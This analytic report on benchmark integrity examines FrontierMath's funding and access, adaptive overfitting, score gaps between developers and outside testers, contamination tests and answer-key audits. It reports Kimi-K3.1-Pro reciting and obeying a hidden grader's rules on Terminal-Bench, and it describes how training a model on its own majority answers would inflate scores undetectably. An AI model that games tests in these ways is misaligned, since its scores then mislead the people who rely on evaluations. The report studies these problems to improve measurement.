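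A cheaper improvement is to test a competitor's model too. If the held-out problems are easier, as they may be on Tier 4, a model whose developer has seen neither group should also score higher on them, and the custodian can subtract that model's gap between the two groups from the gap for the funder's model. The subtraction adds chance variation from the second model's results, so it makes the estimate more precise only if the two models' results on individual problems have a correlation above 0.5. It also assumes that problems are about equally easy for both models.

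### Learning from repeated scores

Best-of-ten selection assumes that the ten versions existed before anyone saw a score. Engineers usually look at one score and then decide what to try next, and this adaptive use of a test can inflate scores far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example. Someone fills in 1,000 answer sheets for a test of 300 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submits them all, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question as most of the kept sheets do. The best single sheet will score around 59%, but the majority vote will score around 85%, even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. Every kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the inflation from picking the best one grows roughly as √((log k)/n), whereas the inflation from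 an attack like this grows as √(k/n).

The same thing can happen in good faith. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which an imaginary analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst's mistake was to use the held-out examples both to choose measurements and to test the classifier.

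Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. For each model, the program compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. The number of queries it can safely answer can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

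The mathematical guarantee assumes that the problems are independent draws from one population and that the developer has no other access to them. For 100 queries, an error of at most ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem also requires more than a million problems. The proof is deliberately conservative, and the method worked with 10,000 examples in the experiment, but a benchmark of 300 problems is still far too small.

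A cruder rule from the same paper does work at that size. If the custodian gives only b yes-or-no replies, such as whether a model has passed 50%, there are at most 2ᵇ possible sequences of replies, and the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. Under a standard bound, the chance that a model's score on 300 independent problems is 15 points too high is below 1 in 700,000. After ten replies, that chance is still below 1 in 700. But for an error of ten points, the bound is useless after ten replies.

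Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where the organiser has to show some kind of ranking. It works as follows:

1. The leaderboard starts without a score.
2. A participant submits a model, and the organiser calculates its score on the hidden answers.
3. If that score beats the participant's published best by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
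4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score and reveals nothing else.

With a step of five points and a published best of 25%, a developer whose new version scores 28% is told "25%" again, and one whose version scores 31% is told "30%". The developer therefore never sees small lucky gains. In the coin-tossing attack, nearly all the sheets would reveal nothing, because each new record makes the next one less likely.

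Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k/n)^(1/3), even if participants use every earlier reply to design the next submission. For 1,000 submissions (k) and 300 problems (n), that is about 28 points, ignoring the constant factor, so here too the guarantee is of little use for a small benchmark. The practical version, which sets its own step from the statistical uncertainty of each improvement, performed well in a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website. The ranking hardly changed, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

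The guarantee covers one account per participant and one overall score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Separate task scores also cause problems, because a model can set a record on some combination of tasks without being better overall. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four sets of language-model tests with thousands of submissions. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between scores on the reused test and on fresh data averaged 4.1 points when the leaderboard revealed only new overall records. It averaged 8.4 points when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every model that no earlier model had matched on every task.

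Neither method protects problems that the developer already holds with their answers, because no custodian can then round the score or count the queries.

Experience with older benchmarks is much more reassuring than the theory. When researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that to differences between the old and new images. The models' relative progress largely carried over to the new test sets, and a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting, as Allouah and Duchi point out. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are unwittingly following the Ladder.

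That record is only partly relevant to FrontierMath, because ImageNet has 50,000 test images and its users competed on roughly equal terms. A tuned model's score is more misleading when its rivals are untuned. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* cites a case in which one deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of a set of leaderboards.

### Why open answers leak less, and when that stops helping

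The number of possible answers also explains some of the good experience, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which reviews the research. On a yes-or-no question, a developer who learns that "yes" is wrong knows the right answer, but learning that one answer to the bead problem is wrong still leaves trillions of candidates.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives a limit on how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. If a test has n questions, each with m equally likely answers, k submissions can inflate the score by at most about √(k/(nm)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. Where the first limit applies, a four-option test withstands about twice as many submissions as a yes-or-no test. With trillions of possible answers, only the k/n limit applies,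 and blind guessing is impractical because the attack that comes near that limit needs more submissions than there are possible answers. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much inflation is possible for any given m, k and n.

These limits hold even if the developer can read every question, as OpenAI could with the 50 FrontierMath problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. But they assume that the developer has no idea which answers are likely. Feldman and colleagues dropped that assumption in a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. A good model's top two guesses usually include the right label, so for most images the attacker only has to choose between two. Using this and 5,000 submissions, their best attack raised the score by about three points.

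A model that is strong at mathematics provides a much better shortcut. The developer can run it a hundred times on each of the 50 problem statements and use the most common answers as its own key. Such a key would have been nearly useless when models solved 2% of FrontierMath. But if the most common answer is right for 40 of the 50 problems, the developer has most of the key without receiving any solutions, and a few scores from the custodian could help it choose between candidate answers to the other 10.

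FrontierMath gives a model one submission per problem, so a model that finds the right answer in 40 of 100 attempts earns 0.4 points on average. Training the model on its own most common answer could raise that average close to 1 without making it better at any other problem, so the gain would be undeserved even though the model found the answer itself. This training would also raise scores on both visible and held-out problems, so comparing them would not reveal it.

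Withholding only the solutions therefore protects a test well while models solve few of the problems, but poorly once they solve about half. The weakness hardly matters when models score near 98%, as OpenAI's newest models do on Tier 4, because the score has little room left to rise. Epoch AI's later practice of withholding the problem statements too protects the test better at every stage, as long as the developer doesn't collect the statements while its model is taking the test.

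### When it pays to shade a result

Money partly determines how an evaluator would use this room for error. Let G be the future profit it expects from pleasing a client, π the chance that somebody detects a shaded result, and L the loss if that happens. An evaluator that cares only about money will shade the result if G > πL.

Suppose a favourable score raises an evaluator's chance of winning another contract, worth $1 million in profit, by 20 percentage points. The expected gain from shading the score upward is then $200,000. If exposure would cost the evaluator $3 million, a 5% chance of exposure gives an expected loss of $150,000, so shading the score upward is profitable. At a 10% chance, the expected loss rises to $300,000 and exceeds the gain.

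The weak point is π, because a 50-problem holdout usually misses a five-point exaggeration and a secret key prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The model also assumes that the evaluator knows these quantities and has no scruples. Many people wouldn't falsify a score for any G, so the inequality is better for identifying who is under pressure than for predicting who will give in. People under pressure may also bias a result unintentionally, by picking the more generous of two defensible test conditions.

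Economists developed the idea for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default and charge the companies that issue the bonds. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that privately receives a good or bad signal about an investment. The issuer sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that calls a bad investment good loses its future profits if the investment defaults, because investors then recognise the lie. It inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected loss. If its signals are right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and its future profits are worth $10 million, that loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.8 million.

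Inflation also requires investors who take ratings at face value, since sophisticated ones would ignore an agency that always gives good marks. The model predicts more inflation in booms, when trusting investors are common and defaults are rare, and for clients who bring a lot of business. An AI evaluator with a handful of large customers in a booming industry fits that description well. The assumption that users will recognise a lie afterwards transfers worst to AI, because a wrong benchmark score leads to nothing as clear as a default, and users may be disappointed for many reasons.

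Refusing developers' money can leave a benchmark underfunded. Esposito and Zhang model a benchmark producer that receives only a fraction of the value it creates and so spends too little on quality. If that value rises with the square root of spending, a producer that receives 30% of it will spend 9% of the ideal amount. A developer's money can make up the shortfall. In their model, though, a score consists of true ability, a systematic bias and random noise, and better problems reduce only the noise. If the funder also influences the choice of problems, the benchmark may become both more precise and more biased.

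### Shopping among honest testers

Scores can be too high even if every evaluator is honest. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp assume that each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast and that issuers can shop for the one they like. The published ratings are then biased upward because issuers choose the favourable ones. If two honest testers each have a standard error of three points, the higher of their two scores will on average be 1.7 points too high. If the product is harder to assess and the standard error doubles, so does the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that rating inflation appeared only recently, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, because the assets had become more complex. Their result depends on buyers not allowing for the ratings they never see.

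Bolton and colleagues find that two competing rating agencies often serve the market less well than one, because issuers have more opportunities to buy only good ratings. They recommend that issuers pay before seeing the rating, which in their model removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Issuers could still shop around for good ratings, so they would also require agencies to publish every rating they produce. And since an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work carefully, they want somebody to oversee its methods.

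Epoch AI's right to publish its results on FrontierMath has part of the effect of the publication rule. Payment in advance would be less effective for an AI evaluator than for the agencies in the model. It stops this year's fee from depending on this year's score, but an evaluator that relies on a few developers still has a reason to please them to win next year's contract.

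## Developers' scores compared with outside re-runs

An independent re-run is the most direct check on a self-reported score, but few models have both. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) pools published results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU. Of these models, 383 had scores only from outsiders, 6 had scores only from their developers, and 12 had scores from both. Of 40 technical reports released with new models that anyone can download, eight included a third-party evaluation, according to *The novelty exposed* (2026). Twenty-two took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, where the test conditions may have been different.

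### Two scores for o3 and o3-mini

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the time that the model had run "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap was wider for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

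To explain the difference in scores, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or different problems. OpenAI's results may come from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

The change of problems can explain only part of the difference in scores. The 11% that o3-mini scored on 290 problems is about 32 correct answers. Suppose all 32 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, along with the ten problems Epoch AI later made public, all of which o3-mini could solve. The model would then have solved 42 of the 180, or 23%, still well short of the 32% that OpenAI reported. The same calculation for o3 gives about 22%, against a reported 25%. The change of problems could therefore account for most of the o3 gap, but only if the released o3 failed on practically every problem that was new in the larger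 set. That is hard to believe, because the easiest quarter of the collection was at the level of student competitions and undergraduate courses.

More computation is a better explanation. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who was in a position to know, wrote in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had let its models reason for far longer than ordinary users can. He added that the models often used the extra time to catch their own mistakes.

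It is less clear that more computing power alone could triple a score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the score of a later model, GPT-5, rose from 25% to 29% when it was given ten times its usual token budget. GPT-5 had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems under the usual budget, so some of the four-point gain was probably luck. Epoch AI then ran the model 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once.

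| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

A system that made 32 attempts and always recognised a correct one would thus score 46%, or 1.6 times the single-run figure. OpenAI's score for o3-mini was 2.9 times Epoch AI's. The GPT-5 figures therefore suggest that something besides computing contributed to the o3-mini gap. They don't refute the computing explanation, because a weaker model may gain more from extra attempts, and reasoning for longer is different from starting again.

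The most obvious explanation for the gap is a difference in the software used to run the model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 20% with eight tries at each problem without Python and 32% on the first attempt with it, so the tool made a large difference. But Epoch AI's software also let models run Python, so if software explains the gap, OpenAI must have used Python more effectively. OpenAI has not described its software in enough detail for outsiders to check this, and Epoch AI wrote at the time that it lacked "full insight" into the company's methods.

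The o3 model that OpenAI tested in December was a prerelease version, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana adds that it used more computing power than the version on sale in April. Buyers could not get the model that scored 25%, which is a fair complaint even if OpenAI measured that score correctly.

Prior access to the answer key can't by itself produce these gaps, though many people suspected it as the cause. Epoch AI re-ran the models largely on problems whose solutions OpenAI already held, so a model that had learned those solutions would have scored well for Epoch AI too. Prior access could widen the gap only through something that OpenAI used and Epoch AI didn't have, such as the prerelease o3 or software that engineers had tuned on the problems.

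One detail does fit that suspicion. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, only slightly below its 32% overall, whereas Epoch AI found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. OpenAI's figures were for the model's high reasoning setting and Epoch AI's finding was for the medium one. Tuning on the problems could narrow the gap between tiers, but so could the high setting's extra computing, if the hard problems are the ones that need it. The difference could also be due to chance. If a quarter of the 180 problems were in the hardest tier, the standard error of that 28% would be nearly seven percentage points.

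The published data therefore show that the change of problems doesn't fully explain the difference in o3-mini's scores, but they don't show how much of the rest is due to computing, software or model version. Separating these would require running the released o3-mini with OpenAI's software on Epoch AI's problems and changing one condition at a time.

OpenAI and Epoch AI have since found a compromise for at least one system. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers, which gave an average score of 27%. This arrangement lets the developer use as much computing as it likes without grading its own work. Newer scores also agree better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50% on Tiers 1–3, the same score Epoch AI had measured, although OpenAI may have copied the figure.

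Outside scores can also be wrong. When Epoch AI tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, technical errors kept the model from answering 21 of the 290 problems after at least ten retries, and Epoch AI marked all 21 wrong. The published score was 10%, so the failures could have lowered it substantially. Epoch AI disclosed the problem and later re-ran the model without trouble. It also disclosed that a bug had caused it to run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort instead of high, as intended, a difference of two points on its standard test. A developer knows its own system better and is less likely to make such mistakes, at least ones that lower its score.

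### Problems OpenAI had and problems it didn't

If a developer has seen only some of a benchmark's problems, a re-run can reveal the effect of that access as a difference between scores on the seen and held-out problems. In March 2025 a FrontierMath contributor commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that no results for a held-out set seemed to be public. Epoch AI has since published this comparison for three OpenAI models. The percentages in the last column are this report's own calculations, made with a standard test for small samples.

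| Model and problems | Correct where OpenAI has the solutions | Correct where it does not | Chance of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 22% |

Epoch AI said the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed "no evidence of over-fitting". But a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, which strengthens the suspicion that the 20 withheld problems are easier. The other two Tier 4 rows add little evidence, because successive OpenAI models tend to solve the same problems.

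Epoch AI could check this against models from other developers using results it already has. In the test that produced the GPT-5 Pro figures, it also ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on the same 48 problems, but it published the split only for GPT-5 Pro.

All four comparisons predate June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The old errors might be a better test of whether a model had learned the answer key than the comparison of scores, because such a model would repeat the key's wrong answers and a model that reasoned correctly would not. A few matches with wrong fifteen-digit integers would be hard to explain any other way, unless the model could have reached them by making the same mistake as the problem's author. Epoch AI has the old keys and the logs of past runs, so the check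 would take very little work.

### Agreement on GPQA

Epoch AI also tested one leading model from each of eight companies on the hardest part of GPQA, a public multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and compared its results with the scores the companies had reported. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare.

Seven of the eight reported scores came from the developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed.

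| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Each of these tests is weak on its own. With a standard error of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have added four points to its score, and in some cases six, without a significant result. The average is more informative because the seven developers' scores are 1.1 points above Epoch AI's on average, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the average exaggeration is probably between −0.9 and 3.1 points. This makes it very unlikely that developers generally inflate GPQA scores by five or ten points.

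Developers' scores may still have a small upward bias. Six of the seven differences are positive, which would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if exaggeration and understatement were equally likely. The standard errors are also probably too large for this comparison. They allow for luck in which questions GPQA contains, but both parties used the same questions, so that luck affects both scores alike. If the remaining noise is only half as large, the 1.1-point difference would be statistically significant, though it would still hardly matter to anybody choosing a model.

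This suggests that developers run public tests honestly, at least for the flagship models that attract the most scrutiny. It doesn't support the same conclusion about FrontierMath, because only OpenAI can run that test at will and the published conditions differ much more.

### Why other studies found larger gaps

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* states that outside scores are often "substantially lower" than developers' own. Its only source for this is *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), in which the Stanford research centre CRFM re-ran many models on MMLU under uniform conditions. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the largest differences are about five points.

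Five points is a lot on a test where the leading models scored close together, but it is much smaller than the threefold difference on FrontierMath. It may also have an innocent cause, such as a difference in prompting method. Stanford CRFM gives the example of Google's Gemini Ultra, which scored 83.7% on MMLU when it answered after seeing five worked examples, and 90.04% when it reasoned its way to an answer several times. Google compared the higher figure with a GPT-4 score that OpenAI had obtained by the simpler method. An outsider who used the simpler method on both models would have exposed the mismatch.

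The GPQA comparison may show smaller differences because it came later. By 2025 most leading models reasoned at length before answering without any special prompt, so developers had less to gain from clever prompting. But test conditions still matter a lot when a model has to act as well as answer questions. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio, the same model scores 62.7% through the benchmark's standard interface.

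Developers may choose favourable conditions without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for similar texts. These models take a short instruction, or prompt, with each task. The researchers ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that, for most models, the developer's published score was above the median result. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but points out that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that worked best during development, which raises the score in the same way as reporting the best of ten model versions.

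A re-run can catch this kind of selection only if the tester knows what the developer did. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98% of 5,079 published MMLU-Pro results lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. It also found 11 cases in which a model's score changed noticeably with the setup, and six in which different organisations reported noticeably different scores for the same model. Without the missing details, readers usually can't find out why two scores differ.

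### New questions for old tests

Agreement between a developer's GPQA score and an outsider's is not evidence that the model hadn't seen the questions, because a model that had memorised the answers would give them in both runs. Public questions do end up in training material. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large collection of web text that researchers use for training and found 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a school science test. Such a search can't show whether a particular model learned from the copies. It can also miss paraphrases and translations, which, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes, can expose a model to a question without matching its wording.

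Researchers can test for memorisation by writing new questions that are as similar as possible to the old ones and checking whether scores fall. The best-known early example is GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2024 as a counterpart to GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little.

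MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, applies the idea to programming. It takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and changes the requirements or the starting code, for example by adding a rule that filenames must be lowercase. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the experiment with two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

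Drops of 13 and 16 points are probably too large to be chance, but familiarity with the original tasks may not explain all of the decline. The altered tasks could be harder because they add a requirement that a model can get wrong. That would lower every model's score by a similar amount, which is roughly what happened. Lower scores on the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were ambiguous in the same way. Testing a model that had certainly never been trained on the original tasks would show whether the altered ones are harder, but it is hard to find such a model that is also good enough to solve them.

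Other researchers look for knowledge that a model could only have got from the test. In one method, they hide an option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study in which GPT-4 guessed the missing MMLU option correctly 57% of the time. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports results from this method for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly written questions than on three older benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options correctly, presumably because options often follow a pattern, so a correct guess is only weak evidence of memorisation.

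*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found stronger evidence in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. Some models produced other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a misspelling of "example" in one of them. It also produced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and no GPQA questions.

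An outside re-run of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on GPQA would probably reproduce the score Baidu reported, including whatever leaked answers added to it. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models they tested. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. Leaving the leaked questions out would have been more forgiving and also informative. The method also can't show that a model had no leaked questions in its training data, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

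The same paper tested for leaks from a hidden answer key. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out computer tasks and hidden programs check the results. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden program checks. Asked this way, it stated hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

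Some of the 34 matches are probably good guesses, since harmony textbooks also give vocal ranges, or mistakes by the automatic judge that counted them. But the earlier model could have made those guesses too. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), whose work the paper repeats, provide stronger evidence. They edited task instructions to contradict a hidden rule and found that the newer Kimi model kept following the rule. An ordinary re-run would have shown only the model's high score.

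Outside re-runs are good at detecting scores inflated by how a developer ran the test, such as with more compute, a better prompt, an unreleased version or a lucky run. They miss inflation that comes from the model itself, including memorised answers and tuning to the problems. New questions can detect this, but only people who can see a private benchmark's existing problems can write close counterparts. For FrontierMath, that means Epoch AI, or mathematicians working with the consent of both Epoch AI and OpenAI.

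## Audits that found errors in the answer keys

An outside group that re-runs a benchmark uses the original answer key, so it repeats any mistakes in the key. In 2025 and 2026, auditors checked the keys of several leading benchmarks, and each audit put the share of faulty or disputed problems at 15% or more.

### How a wrong key changes the scores

Suppose two models can solve 60% and 50% of a benchmark's 300 problems, but the key is wrong for a third of them. If neither model ever gives the key's wrong answers, they will score 40% and 33%. The better model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from about 2.5 standard errors to 1.7, so a real difference could look like chance. Scores also can't rise above 67%, which people may mistake for a limit of AI.

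Something like this may have happened with FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of the models of the time. *AI in math*, an overview of Epoch AI's work, reports that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, as Epoch AI later suspected, and models had solved none of those, only about a tenth of the benchmark was both sound and unsolved.

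Hard benchmarks are prone to wrong keys because organisers select questions that leading models fail, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A question with a wrong answer nearly always passes this filter. If 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong answers and the models solve 80% of the other 95, 24 questions remain, and about a fifth of them (5) have wrong answers.

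### FrontierMath's errors lasted 19 months

Epoch AI had early warning of errors. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second review of 35 problems found wrong answers in two and missing assumptions in six. If those were eight different problems, the error rate in the sample was 23%, but with so few problems reviewed, the true rate could be nearly 40%.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it changed any scores. It released the corrected version 2 on 12 June.

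| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final figure may be higher than May's because it includes non-fatal errors. These totals don't separate wrong answers from ambiguous statements or faulty grading programs, so we can't tell from them how far the old scores understated what models could do.

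Secrecy helps to explain why the errors lasted so long, because most mathematicians who could have spotted a mistake never saw the problems. The few public problems had mistakes too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula. It had been public for about four months, apparently without anyone reporting the mistake. Several models correctly answered another public problem as written, but its author had meant to ask a different question. Publishing a problem lets careful readers check it, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

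Scores rose across the board on FrontierMath version 2 and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* in the news digest Backlist, as one would expect if the errors had held all the models back about equally. But Epoch AI started with a selection of notable models and left Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT Pro models for later, so the first comparison probably omitted some of the strongest.

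OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which would mean it missed about one of the 41 private problems in version 2. Under the old key, a model that answered every problem correctly would probably have scored far less. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 points on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, which combines several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the same model solved 2 of 68 previously unsolved problems (3%), while the other four models tested solved none. That test needs no secret key because a computer checks the proofs.

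### Two corrections that helped only OpenAI's models

Epoch AI had already corrected two Tier 4 problems on 23 January 2026. The grading program for one was faulty, so Epoch AI regraded answers from earlier runs and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. The statement of the other problem was wrong, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each correction added about two percentage points to a model's score, and GPT-5.2 Pro gained from both. Every model that gained was made by OpenAI, which funded the benchmark.

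This is not evidence of bias. OpenAI had the strongest models on Tier 4 at about that time. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.2 Pro at 31%, against a previous record of 19%, so it was more likely than its rivals to have solved any given problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19%, so it qualified for another attempt at the second problem. Epoch AI says it found the faults itself, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked for the changes.

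But Epoch AI already knew the models' scores when it decided which to re-run. The 10% cut-off was a sensible way to save money, since a weak model would rarely solve a research-level problem, but a 20% cut-off would have excluded Gemini and been just as easy to defend. If Epoch AI had published the rule in advance, readers would have had no reason to wonder about its motives.

Rules matter even more when a developer holds the key, because the developer can gain even if every error it reports is genuine. Suppose a third of a 300-problem key is wrong, and two models each solve half of the problems with correct keys and half of those with wrong keys. Both score 100 out of 300. The first model's developer reviews the problems its model was marked wrong on and reports the 50 where the model was right and the key was wrong. The rival model solved 35 of those. After the corrections, the first model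 has 150 points and the rival has 135, a lead of five percentage points. Correcting the other 50 errors in the key would remove the lead, because the rival solved 15 of those problems and the first model solved none.

A custodian can prevent this by publishing rules before anyone sees the scores. A complaint about one answer should lead to a check of the whole key, or at least a random sample, because a custodian that checks only disputed answers will favour whoever disputes the most. The people who rule on an answer should not know which models gave it. The rules should also define what counts as an error and specify which models the custodian will re-run. Epoch AI already numbers its versions, logs its corrections and keeps a page for the old edition online. The June review was also fairer than the January corrections because it covered all four tiers.

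### Outsiders check Humanity's Last Exam

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, as Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam*. That was a good reason to check the answers, and anyone could check the public ones without asking permission. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

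The organisers' own estimate was lower. After two main rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at 18%, but it would have been 25% with a single reviewer per question. Part of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's may therefore depend on how many experts have to agree that an answer is wrong. The organisers also set up HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* offers a reward to the first member of the public to report each serious error.

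The largest audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company whose Qwen models compete on such benchmarks. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty ones, under a rule that a repair must not change what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because they depended on unstated assumptions or on knowledge the experts lacked.

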